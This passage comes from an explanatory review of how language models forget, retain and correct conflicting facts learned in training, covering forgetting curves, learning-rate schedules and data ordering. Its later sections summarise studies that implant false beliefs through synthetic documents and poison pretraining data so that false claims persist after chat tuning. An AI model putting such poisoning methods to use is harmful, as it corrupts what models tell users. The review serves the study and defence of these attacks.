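| 1,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| About 22,000 | 0% |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the roughly 1,500 updates that the experimenters observed. They estimated the zero point at 87 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 updates.

These are shares of a gain in log-probability, so the probability itself falls faster. Suppose ten exposures raise the probability of firm A from 0.001 to 0.1, a hundredfold increase. After 1,000 updates, 31% of the log-probability gain is left. That is an increase of 100^0.31, or about fourfold, so the probability has fallen to about 0.004.

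Fading alone would produce a recency effect. Suppose firm A and firm B had equal gains, with firm A's peak 10,000 updates ago and firm B's 100 updates ago. Firm A keeps 8% of its gain and firm B keeps 54%. The difference, which determines how far the odds favour firm B, is

0.23 log₁₀(age of A / age of B)

The difference depends on the ratio of the ages. After another 10,000 updates on unrelated text, the ages are 20,000 and 10,100, and the difference has shrunk from 46 points to 7. So by this formula, fading strongly favours the later claim only while that claim is recent. The calculation leaves out any direct competition between the two claims, which Chang and colleagues did not test.

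### What makes a claim fade faster

Exact copies raised the scores more than paraphrases did, but much of that advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 updates after the last exposure. On reworded sentences, the slope was 0.24 for copies and 0.20 for paraphrases at the earliest checkpoint, and 0.21 for both at the latest. A model might therefore retain a claim about Ruth Amsel slightly longer after seeing forty differently worded pages than after seeing forty copies of one page, though the evidence is uneven.

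Batch size seemed to matter far more. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 raised the slope from 0.23 to 0.32 and lowered the projected zero point from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. Much of that 35-fold drop occurs because each update with the smaller batch covers a sixteenth as much text. Counted in updates, the zero point fell only from about 21,000 to 9,400.

A lower learning rate slowed the fading. The learning rate at the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint was less than half the rate at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, and the projected zero point was 295 billion tokens away, more than three times as far. When the experimenters used the same constant learning rate at every checkpoint, the slope of the fading was no longer consistently lower at later checkpoints.

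Chang and colleagues infer that a claim must recur before the gain from its previous exposure has gone, or the gains will never accumulate. In a shuffled run of 500,000 updates, Firm A's forty pages would appear about 12,500 updates apart, and by the curve, 6% of each gain would remain when the next page appeared. Firm B's four pages would appear 125,000 updates apart, so each gain would be gone before the next page. Firm A's ten-to-one advantage in exposures could then become a much larger advantage in probability. Gu and colleagues also found that rare facts may go unlearned, but attributed this to limited capacity.

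### One exposure near the end of training

That inference relies on the extrapolated part of the curve. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* provides a longer record. It re-ran the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with thousands of documents inserted, most of them only once. Each inserted document had a similar counterpart that a coin flip had left out. The paper measured how much more probable the inserted text became than in the original run. This tests memory for a document's wording more directly than memory for any single fact in it.

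The experimenters had only one checkpoint per 1,000 updates, so their "peak" came on average 495 updates after the exposure, when the steepest part of the fall was already over. Chang and colleagues' curve, rescaled to start from the same delay, gives similar figures:

| Updates since the exposure | Measured share of the peak left | Share from the rescaled curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 71% |
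| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 12% |

The close match is partly luck, because the models and measures differ. In the last row, the model forgot the documents more slowly than the curve predicts, perhaps because the learning rate was falling to zero.

This forgetting was not visible in the final checkpoint, where documents inserted near the start of training had about the same effect as documents inserted near the end. The early documents had a peak effect about four times as large, because the learning rate was higher, but they kept only 21% of it, while the latest documents kept 82%. The two differences almost cancelled, as they do in the toy model under the schedule that gives every exposure the same weight, but they would not have cancelled under a different schedule.

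More copies made the initial effect stronger. Papers inserted 32 times had 31 times the effect of papers inserted once. But repetition did not stop the fading. In *Hubble* (2025), memory for text inserted 256 times peaked at the last insertion and then declined. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that other training data tended to counteract the memorization of heavily repeated sequences in the Pythia models, which suggests that repeated exposure helps by offsetting this loss.

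### Claims that contradict common knowledge

A claim's content can also affect how long it lasts. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted five absurd claims, each phrased 200 ways, while fine-tuning Google's PaLM 8B model on sets of instructions and answers. One claim was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago. For comparison, they also wrote a mundane passage that used the same keywords sensibly, and a version of the absurd claim with its words in random order. They checked whether the model still predicted keywords such as "Uranus" and "79" in their places in the text.

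The absurd claims lasted much longer than the mundane and jumbled passages. The model still predicted some of their keywords more than 10,000 updates after the last exposure, even for claims it had trained on only ten times. Forgetting was fast at first and then seemed to level off. This need not conflict with Chang and colleagues' result, because a logarithmic curve also looks almost flat after a few thousand updates on a linear time axis.

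The model also learned from spaced exposures. One presentation every 1,200 batches was enough for it to predict every keyword, and the gain from each presentation lasted until the next. These survival times are hard to compare with those from Chang and colleagues because the batch sizes were so different. In most of these experiments a batch held just two examples, so an inserted claim made up half of it, while in Chang and colleagues' main runs a passage shared its batch with more than two thousand other sequences.

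The absurd claims contradicted what PaLM had learned in pretraining, but nothing in the fine-tuning data corrected them. Sun and colleagues compared the directions in which the fine-tuning data and an absurd claim moved the model's parameters. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, compared with 0.88 for two successive blocks of the same claim. The fine-tuning data therefore did little to reinforce or undo the claim. This helps explain why the claim survived, but not why the mundane passages faded sooner, since the comparison covered only absurd claims.

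The surviving claims also affected unrelated answers. After training on the Uranus claim, the model used "79" when asked how fast mammals run. A follow-up with 1,320 texts, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), found that the probability the model assigned to a text's keywords before training predicted the strength of this side effect.

### How new people damage facts about old ones

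Zucchet and colleagues found much faster forgetting with their synthetic biographies. Their models went through a plateau before learning about individuals. During it, they formed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the answer. A new model given these patterns from a trained one skipped the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the finished model does not retain data from before the plateau ends, so a claim that appeared only before that point would have little effect on the finished model.

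Uneven exposure shortens the plateau, but the model then learns slowly about people who rarely appear in the training data. Training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way recalled 95% of their attributes. A model trained on only 83,000 of them for the whole run recalled 98% of that group's attributes, or 63% of the attributes of all 128,000.

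The experimenters then took a model that had learned the biographies of 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the old facts collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about anyone new. This happened even though the new biographies didn't contradict the old ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, and replaying the old biographies prevented only part of it.

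Fine-tuning on people already in the training data caused no such collapse. In one test, the model recalled facts about a group of frequently mentioned people well, but only about half of the facts about the rest. Further training on the rest raised that share to nearly 70%. The damage therefore came from adding unfamiliar people, not from the biography format alone. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that forgetting was milder in Chang and colleagues' study because the data there changed less.

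They also trained models on several groups of people in turn, lowering the learning rate as they went. When the rate was very low by the end, a model could remember the second-to-last group better than the last. This fits the toy model's prediction that a steep enough fall in the rate favours earlier claims.

Marek, Cho and colleagues found in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that models trained close to their capacity could not absorb new information without overwriting old information. When models had spare capacity, a low learning rate reduced forgetting, but they then needed many more updates to learn the new material.

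### Recovery before a document returns

A model can begin to recover a forgotten text before it sees that text again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten updates on each article before moving to the next, and repeated the cycle five times. In the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had regained more than half of what it had forgotten.

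They call this *anticipatory recovery*. It did not happen when they shuffled the other articles in each cycle. The model never had two articles in the same context, so it could not have learned their order from seeing them together. Training seems to have made the model treat neighbouring articles alike, so that updates on the hundredth article also improved its predictions on the first. The parameters moved in a spiral, returning near an earlier position once per cycle.

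Anticipatory recovery was weak at 160 million parameters and much stronger at 410 million and above. Small random changes to the articles weakened it but didn't eliminate it. Ordinary pretraining doesn't repeat documents in a fixed order, so anticipatory recovery is unlikely to restore firm A's claim there. But if a model is trained repeatedly on a small dataset in a fixed order, its preference between two claims could depend on where in the cycle training stops.

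Training on text that happens to overlap with something a model has stopped reproducing can also bring it back. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes email addresses that researchers could extract from a model, then could not, and then could again after the model trained on text that shared some of the same token sequences.

### Lost facts and inaccessible ones

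If a forgotten claim can return without another exposure, some trace of it must have remained in the parameters. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that accuracy on an old task often falls because the first updates on a new task disrupt how the model applies its knowledge, while much of the knowledge survives. Brief training on a few old examples can restore the lost performance, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn every fact.

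Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed that a model can partly recover old facts without training on any old examples. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people. For each attribute, such as home town, group 1's answers came from one half of a list and group 2's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model only on new people, whose answers all came from group 2's half. Recall of group 1 collapsed, partly returned as this fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined steadily from the start.

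The collapse happened because questions about different people produce partly similar activations. Every update on a new person pushed this shared part towards the new answers, and the activations for the old people moved with it. For an old fact a, the change in the scores of the possible answers after t updates is

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

where c is the average change over group 1's facts about the same attribute, and v_a is the remainder, specific to that fact. Suppose Ruth Amsel's scores are 6 for firm A, 4 for other firms in its half of the list and 3 for firms in the other half. If c adds 5 to every firm in the other half, they reach 8 and the model stops answering "firm A". But firm A still leads its own half, and subtracting c restores the right answer.

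When Palit and colleagues subtracted c in their trained model, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline was left. The recovery depended on *normalisation*, a step in the network that rescales activations to a standard size. As the shared part grew, normalisation shrank the part that distinguished one person from another. At first this barely harmed predictions about the new people, because the model did not yet know them. Once it had learned them individually, the large shared part made those predictions worse, so further training reduced it, for old people as well as new. The v_a changes kept accumulating and gradually erased the old facts.

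The same test was repeated on OLMo 2 1B, using real facts that the model already knew. When it was fine-tuned on invented people with randomly assigned companies and cities, its recall of the known facts collapsed and then recovered. When it was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers, recall declined and never recovered, probably because the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared change stayed useful. In both cases, removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the missing facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model still stored those facts, though it comes from one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

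An experimenter testing the effect of training order could therefore mistake a hidden claim for an erased one. If a model stops naming firm A soon after training on new pages, the experimenter needs to test it again later, or retrain it briefly, before concluding that the older claim has been erased.

### When unrelated text is enough

Training on unrelated text can erase a claim the model has only begun to learn. After one exposure, or a few widely spaced ones, the model loses most of what it learned within several thousand updates of ordinary pretraining, and sooner at a high learning rate. It could therefore forget what it learned from firm B's four pages even if no page about firm A follows them.

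A well-learned claim is harder to erase, but the type of text the model trains on afterwards matters more. Sun and colleagues' claim partly survived thousands of updates on instructions and answers unrelated to mammals or Uranus. Training on biographies of new people damaged stored biographies within a few hundred updates, although Palit and colleagues' results suggest that in much of such damage the model can still store the facts but fail to retrieve them. If a model knows both of Amsel's employers, biographies of other people should weaken both claims without necessarily favouring either. But a long run of pages about other employees of firm B could make "firm B" a more likely answer for everyone, including Amsel.

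A competing claim directly affects the model's choice between the two firms. Zhao and Zhu's models took roughly 50 to 120 updates to replace an established value, and most of the switch in Chen's experiment took about 20. Sun and colleagues' claims survived thousands of unrelated updates, but the studies used different models and learning rates, so these numbers can't be compared exactly. Still, for a claim as well established as firm A's, a short run of direct contradictions is much more likely to change the answer than a long stretch of unrelated text.

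## Whether early or late training data carries more weight

A page about Ruth Amsel may affect a model differently depending on when it appears in training. Early on, the network is still forming, so what it learns from the page could shape what it learns later. Near the end, little text remains to overwrite what it learned from the page, but the learning rate is often low and the model may be harder to change. Researchers have mostly studied these effects for whole stages of training, not individual claims.

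### Why a model may learn less from late data

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that language models get worse at taking in new facts as pretraining goes on. Their argument concerns the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers multiplies its input x by a matrix K, applies a nonlinear function f, and combines the rows of a second matrix V:

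FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Earlier research treats the rows of V as *memory vectors* that store facts and language patterns. The term f(xKᵀ) gives each row a coefficient that sets how much it contributes to the output.

*Knowledge entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its use over these vectors. Kim and colleagues average the absolute size of each coefficient over all the tokens in a sample of text, then divide by the total so that the shares pᵢ sum to one. The entropy of a layer is

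H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and knowledge entropy is the sum over all layers. A layer that used four memory vectors equally would have an entropy of 2 bits. If one vector had an 85% share and the others had 5% each, the entropy would be 0.85 bits.

In OLMo 1B and 7B, knowledge entropy fell in every layer throughout pretraining, and it fell most in the last layer. To see whether this affected learning, Kim and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained each further on biomedical text, adding invented passages adapted from Chang and colleagues' study. Later checkpoints learned less about the invented passages, and their scores on six standard tests dropped more. Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting.

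Any two quantities that change steadily during pretraining will correlate, so correlations this high are weaker evidence than they seem. As a stronger test, Kim and colleagues changed knowledge entropy directly by scaling up the weights behind the least active half of the coefficients in the final checkpoint. The altered model learned more and forgot less, while making those coefficients even less active had the opposite effect. However, the model with the scaled-up weights still did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining with similar knowledge entropy, so the narrower use of memory vectors cannot be the whole explanation.

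The learning rate may also contribute. The main comparison used the same rate for every checkpoint, but OLMo's own rate had fallen furthest by the last one, so that checkpoint had the largest jump in learning rate. However, the pattern also held at the other rates Kim and colleagues tried.

These results have opposing implications for conflicting claims. If a model learns less from new pages late in training, it is more likely to keep firm A's older claim, but if it also forgets more at that stage, it is more likely to lose that claim. Kim and colleagues measured forgetting with general test scores, so their results don't show which effect would be larger for a single fact.

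They connect their findings to *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents. The evidence from language models is mostly about fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained for longer forgot more during fine-tuning.

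The learning-rate schedule may cause some of this loss. Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that a falling rate led models into *sharper minima*, where a small change in the parameters increases the loss more. Their models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning when pretrained at a constant rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports a direct test of the link between a falling rate and sharpness, which continued the pretraining of SmolLM3 3B for 2,000 updates with and without a fall in the rate. The result was inconclusive, and the run was probably too short and used different data from the original pretraining.

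### Early data can shape a model without being remembered

Some early data has a large effect on the finished model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* estimates how much the final loss on a test text would change if one training example were missing from the update in which it appeared. For an example used at step s of a run with T steps, the estimate is

influence ≈ η_s g_testᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] g_example

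where g_test and g_example are gradients, η is the learning rate, and H is the Hessian of a later batch. The product in brackets plays the same role as the repeated factor of 1 − r in the toy model. Here, though, later text reduces an example's influence most if it resembles that example. An early page about quantum computing loses more influence if many later pages cover the same subject.

The experimenters applied this method to a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, dividing each batch's influence by its learning rate. Influence was very high at the start, for less than 4% of the run, then stayed low for a long time and rose gradually towards the end. To test whether this pattern was useful, they chose training batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set. Selecting batches this way only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked almost as well as doing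 it throughout. Selecting them only in the brief opening period gave about half the benefit.

This is good evidence that early data matters in language models, but it concerns the loss on general text. A model can benefit from early text that helped it form useful features, even if it later forgets what the text said. In another test, researchers trained GPT-2 for three epochs and looked for the training text with the most influence on an article about a military video game. After the first epoch, the most influential text was an article about the history of war rather than the game article itself.

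To measure what models retain, Bergsma and colleagues tested finished models on every batch from their own training, in the original order. The models predicted early batches about as well as text they had never seen. They did best on later batches, but exactly which ones depended on the learning rate. When the rate fell to zero, they did best on batches slightly before the end of training. *Straight to Zero* reports the same result, and finds that models trained at a constant rate, or at one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, fitted the end of their training data much more closely.

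The large influence of early text does not imply that a model will believe firm A because it saw firm A first. The content of early batches had largely faded, which fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that models retained nothing about individuals seen before their plateau ended.

Smaller networks offer some evidence for *critical periods*, stages when particular data has an unusually strong effect. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small task with a hierarchy of items such as dog, cat and sparrow. Briefly leaving out the dog examples helped the network learn about cats, especially around step 6,000. For sparrows, the most important stage was different. The experimenters measured the change only while the examples were missing, so the test doesn't show a lasting effect.

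### Whether an early order has lasting benefits

*Curriculum learning* presents training examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. In early work on language models, *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (Campos, 2021) found no compelling evidence that it helped, and *Do Data-based Curricula Work?* (2021) reported that it often made results worse.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text by each of six measures of difficulty and averaged the models' scores on eight benchmarks. Sorting by lexical diversity, with the least varied vocabulary first, was one of the most effective methods. The best checkpoint from training in this order scored 1.8% higher than the best from shuffled training, after 17.9% fewer updates.

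Part of this gain might have come from selection rather than order, because a model partway through a sorted corpus has trained only on the easier texts, and the hardest ones may be mostly noise. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that three ordered models had trained on before their best checkpoints, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. These models beat the ones trained on randomly chosen text, so leaving out the hardest texts helped. They did not match the ordered models, so the order of the remaining texts helped too.

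They also tested whether the benefit would last. After the first 10 billion tokens, they trained the sorted and shuffled models on the same 10 billion new tokens in random order. The model that had completed the sorted corpus scored 2.6% higher than the shuffled one, although both had seen the same text. Starting from the best checkpoint gave an advantage of 3.5%, but that model had skipped the hardest texts, so the larger figure reflects both the order of the texts and which ones were included. When this second comparison continued to 100 billion tokens, the advantage was still about 3.1 percentage points.

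The order of early text can therefore affect a model's general ability long after the model has trained on that text. This is only loosely a primacy effect. The ordered model did not favor the text it was trained on first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test which facts it retained.

### Saving selected data for the end

Developers more often act on the opposite idea and save their best data for last. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) gave small specialised datasets a larger share of the training mix near the end. In *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) divided pretraining into a first phase of mostly varied web text and a second with more mathematics, code, Wikipedia and high-quality web pages. According to Bergsma and colleagues, results were best when the second phase covered the final 40% of training.

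These recipes change more than the position of the data. Feng and colleagues also repeated the high-quality sources more often in the second phase, so a claim in those sources would have appeared more often as well as later in training.

Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The code-rich text helped most when it came shortly before this drop, and less when it came at the very end.

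They found a similar pattern when they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model. Text rich in mathematics helped more in the middle of this extra training than at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small because the text made up only 0.14% of the model's total training.

The same reasoning may explain why adding practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of training greatly improved Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero, so it could hardly have learned from the new text. A stronger model may also have had less to gain from the problems. But a correction about Ruth Amsel added in those three updates would probably have had little effect.

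### When the learning rate falls on the best data

Luo and colleagues tested how data order interacts with the learning-rate schedule by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, models trained on text sorted from lowest to highest quality reached a clearly lower validation loss than models trained on shuffled text. When the best text came first, the loss on high-quality text rose as training went on. Sorting from worst to best helped less when the learning rate fell during training, and a longer or steeper fall reduced the benefit further.

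Average benchmark scores show a smaller difference:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually to near zero | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The last row shows one of the remedies Luo and colleagues proposed. A falling learning rate reduces the random noise in a model's parameters, but it also shrinks the updates from the best text, which comes last. Averaging the last six checkpoints reduces noise without shrinking the updates. Luo and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate less, to about a third of its peak. Combining both remedies with sorted text improved the average score by 1.64% over shuffled text with a standard schedule.

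They suggest that earlier curriculum studies found little benefit because the learning rate fell too far during training. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they kept the learning rate constant and found a benefit.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports similar results for a small language model. It compares training with and without a larger share of curated data in the final 10%, under two learning-rate schedules. The model scored best of the four configurations when it received the extra curated data and the learning rate stayed constant until that point, then fell. When the learning rate had been falling all along, the extra curated data made the score slightly worse. The report suggests, without testing it, that the model needed time to adapt to the new data but the learning rate was already too low.

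*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* covers more than 250 training runs that varied when each kind of data appeared and how the learning rate changed. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. If the learning rate fell throughout this second period, the model learned mathematics better when the mathematics started early and was mixed with web text. If the learning rate stayed constant, the model learned it better when all the mathematics came at the end.

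The best results came from introducing the mathematics data while the learning rate was high and lowering the rate later. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, it worked best to lower the rate over only the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained the special data. This gives the new data time to change the model before the lower rate reduces noise.

Zhu and colleagues instead changed the batch size, reducing it when the better data arrived, keeping it low for a while, and then increasing it. Smaller batches allow more updates on the same number of tokens, so they can increase the effect of scarce data. On a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 108 billion tokens of the better data, this raised average accuracy by 1.70 points over a schedule that held the learning rate constant and then lowered it, and by 2.98 points over one that lowered it gradually.

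Late data has an advantage when the training updates are large enough. Whether a model favors claims from the final stage of training therefore depends on that stage's learning rate and batch size as well as on the order of the data.

### From better scores to preferred claims

These studies don't test beliefs directly, because they contain no deliberate contradictions. A page of mathematics doesn't conflict with an ordinary web page in the way that a claim that Ruth Amsel works for firm B conflicts with a claim that she works for firm A. A model can also learn a skill such as algebra from millions of different exercises, but it can learn Amsel's employer only from the few pages that name it. When Kyutai's team gave a 2021 checkpoint a cooldown on 2024 pages, the model's general test score rose, but that score doesn't show whether the model replaced any old answers.

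The weight of a stage can still limit how much a claim in that stage affects the model's preference. Suppose all forty firm A pages appear in the main stage of pretraining and all four firm B pages in the last. If the model's preference followed the total weight of the exposures, as in the toy model, each firm B page would need more than ten times the weight of a firm A page for B to win. A final stage with only a few tiny updates could not give the B pages that much weight. A stage with large updates might, but the ratio can't be inferred from higher benchmark scores.

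Late documents may not carry much more weight than early ones, since documents inserted early and late in OLMo 2 1B's training had about the same effect by the end of training. If the same held for competing claims, appearing later would not by itself help firm B overcome a ten-to-one majority.

Developers can also change the majority by repeating a curated source during midtraining. If the source contains the four firm B pages and is repeated ten times, firm B has forty exposures, as many as firm A. The model might then name firm B because of the repetition, the source's style, or its late position in training.

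## Whether a later correction displaces a false claim

Suppose a model has learned the business directory's misprint and now answers "firm C" when asked where Ruth Amsel works. The rest of its training might never mention her again, might include pages that name firm B, or might include a notice that the directory was wrong and she never worked at firm C. Whether each of these would correct the answer is a separate question, and researchers have studied the first two much more than the third.

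### How firmly models hold a false claim

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-known facts. Part of the text gave plausible wrong answers, such as that hockey players hit a "ball" instead of a "puck". The models gave wrong answers more often as the false share grew, and they tended to switch abruptly after a long stretch without change. When half the text was false, they gave the false answer only about 30% of the time, so their earlier knowledge probably still influenced their answers. The experiment did not then correct the false claims.

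Slocum and colleagues examined how deep such changes can go. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on each of 24 false claims, using 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims concerned events after the model's data ended, so nothing it had learned contradicted them. Others described plausible events that never happened, or made subtle technical errors, such as saying that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group, which they call *egregious*, included the false law of gravity.

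Most of the implanted claims persisted when the models were challenged. They persisted when a prompt warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from first principles. They also persisted through four turns of argument from a second model, to which Llama often responded with details from the invented documents. Extra reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Simple probes of Llama's activations also classified most of the implanted claims as true.

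The egregious claims were much more fragile. The probability that the model gave to the false answer before this training was a good predictor of success, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A false claim is therefore hardest to implant where the model already has firm knowledge that contradicts it. The model would have little such knowledge to contradict a misprint about Ruth Amsel.

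Where a model got a claim also matters. Sutradhar and Roger found that, when challenged, a smaller model gave up a claim from its prompt more readily than one it had learned from documents.

### A game that depends on one fact

Most studies of false training text test models only on the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model's answer to a direct question about the fact predicts what it does when a decision depends on that fact. They continued training eight models on short sentences about capital cities. For a small set of countries, they added 1,000 false statements per country, such as that the capital of France is Berlin.

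Each falsely trained model had a matched control, trained on the same rows in the same positions, with the same schedule and random seed, except that the added statements named the true capital. For two of the models, a second control repeated the truthful training with a different seed to show how much two truthful models differ by chance. The controls are needed because further training on narrow text lowers performance even when the text is true. One model lost 4.4 points on a broad knowledge test after false training, but its truthful control lost only 0.3 points less.

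For the direct test, the experimenters compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after five different sentence openings. The other test was a game called Guess the Capital, which uses eight city cards that the model never sees. For France, the cards would be Paris, Berlin and six others. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities from the cards. Each card has its own pattern of seven answers that would be correct if its city were the capital, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. A fixed rule picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result. Random guessing would find the right card 12.5% of the time.

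Four of the seven questions have different correct answers for Paris and Berlin. Berlin can beat Paris only if the answers favour it on at least three of those four, or on two if it also wins a tie-break. The other three questions have the same correct answer for both cities.

After false training, the models favoured the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the rule picked the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, compared with 0.3% to 6.9% for the controls. If believing a claim includes using it in further reasoning, these models only partly believed the false claims about capitals.

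The direct test could also miss a change. In the runs with the two smallest models, the training text still contained 465 true statements about each country. When the experimenters added 500 false ones, a bare majority, each model favoured the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, each did so in all 33. Even in the 15 cases that the smallest model still got right with 500 false statements, the true capital's lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. These 15 cases also produced 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

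### When later text never mentions the claim

Post-training data usually doesn't address a particular false claim from pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mixed false comparisons, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, into a small share of the pretraining text. They then turned the models into chatbots with ordinary demonstrations and preference data. The models still leaned measurably towards the false answers. However, the false text repeated a limited set of claims many times, so the result doesn't show that a rare misprint would also persist.

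In a more direct version of this test, Tian and Rizoiu took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on the false capitals and gave it 2,048 more updates on geography statements that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in each of the three runs.

The false claim may have grown stronger without any text mentioning it because sentences about other countries' capitals taught the model to complete such prompts with a city name, and the false capital was the city it was then most likely to give. Tian and Rizoiu did not test this explanation. They did try unfamiliar background text in one run each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the models still gave the false capital in 11 and 12 of 12 test sentences, respectively.

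Chang and colleagues' invented facts did fade under unrelated text, but their models were trained on each fact at most ten times, while the Qwen model was trained on 1,000 false statements per country in each of three epochs. The later updates also used a very low learning rate, 0.000003. Training on unrelated text may be enough to remove an error that appeared once, but it works poorly on one that thousands of pages repeated.

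### When later text states the true value

Training on true statements quickly corrects the direct answer. When Tian and Rizoiu trained the same Qwen models on the correct capitals, the models favoured the truth in all 165 direct comparisons after 512 updates and in 163 after 2,048. After the same numbers of updates on other countries, they favoured it in only 9 and 14.

In that study, the false statements had appeared beside true ones, and accuracy in the game had dropped little. It was 88.8% before the correction and 82.7% after it. The corrected models scored higher in some runs, and lower in others, than clean models, which had received the same correction but had never trained on the falsehoods, so the small loss may have come from the extra training. Some trace of the false capitals remained, however. When told to use the false capital in the game, the corrected models did so on 125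 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

The outcome was much worse in a second study, where false statements replaced every true statement about eleven countries and assigned each country the capital of another in the group. After 2,048 updates on the true statements, the models favoured the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below chance. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

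After the correction, the falsely trained models could complete the sentence correctly but had lost the ability to answer this kind of question about these countries. Their low scores in the game therefore do not mean that they still held the false capitals. The same models had scored between 81% and 94% before the correction, so the collapse came with it. Afterwards, the rule picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and the models answered "true" to about half of the questions whether or not "true" was right. Even on the questions that put both capitals on the same side, they were right 39% of the time, against 86% for the corrected clean models.

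Nobody has yet shown why, but the swap may be part of the reason, because the model had to attach every capital to a second country and then move it back. The study with the milder result differed in this and several other ways, so something other than the true statements may have protected the game there. Tian and Rizoiu want to vary these factors one at a time.

The finding also rests on a single small model and three runs, each with its own set of capitals. To isolate the effect of earlier false training, the study compared correction with an equal amount of training on other text, in both falsely trained and clean models. Earlier false training made correction more damaging in all three runs, but the size of the effect varied (67, 27 and 72 percentage points). In a test of the same design on capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected clean models also did badly at the game, so the narrow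 correction text alone could have caused the damage there.

### When the number fades but the story stays

Real misinformation usually makes more than one claim. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs for each kind of text.

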